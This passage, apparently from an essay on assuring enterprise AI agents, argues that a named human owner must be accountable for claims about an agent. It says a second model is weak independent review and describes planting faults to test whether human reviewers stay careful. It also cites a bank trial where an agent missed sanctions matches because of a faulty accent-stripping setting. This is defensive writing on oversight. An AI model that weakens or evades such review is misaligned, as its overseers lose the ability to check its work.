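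A named owner needs the power to act on a claim and the time to examine the evidence. The owner of the claim about R1 could be the head of payments, with the power to switch off the refund tool. A second language model can help with the review but can't be the owner. Koch's scale of independence places a fresh session of the same model only one step above an agent checking itself. The higher levels require an authenticated reviewer who can't alter the work or the criteria, or a separate qualified person, team or organisation.

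Buying the agent from a vendor may not transfer the responsibility either. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable.

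The shop can measure whether reviewers still examine changes carefully before approving them. From time to time, it can send them a change with a planted fault that the automatic checks miss, and block the merge if they approve it. If reviewers catch only two out of ten such faults, their approvals add little protection, and the shop should either give them fewer changes to review or strengthen the automatic checks.
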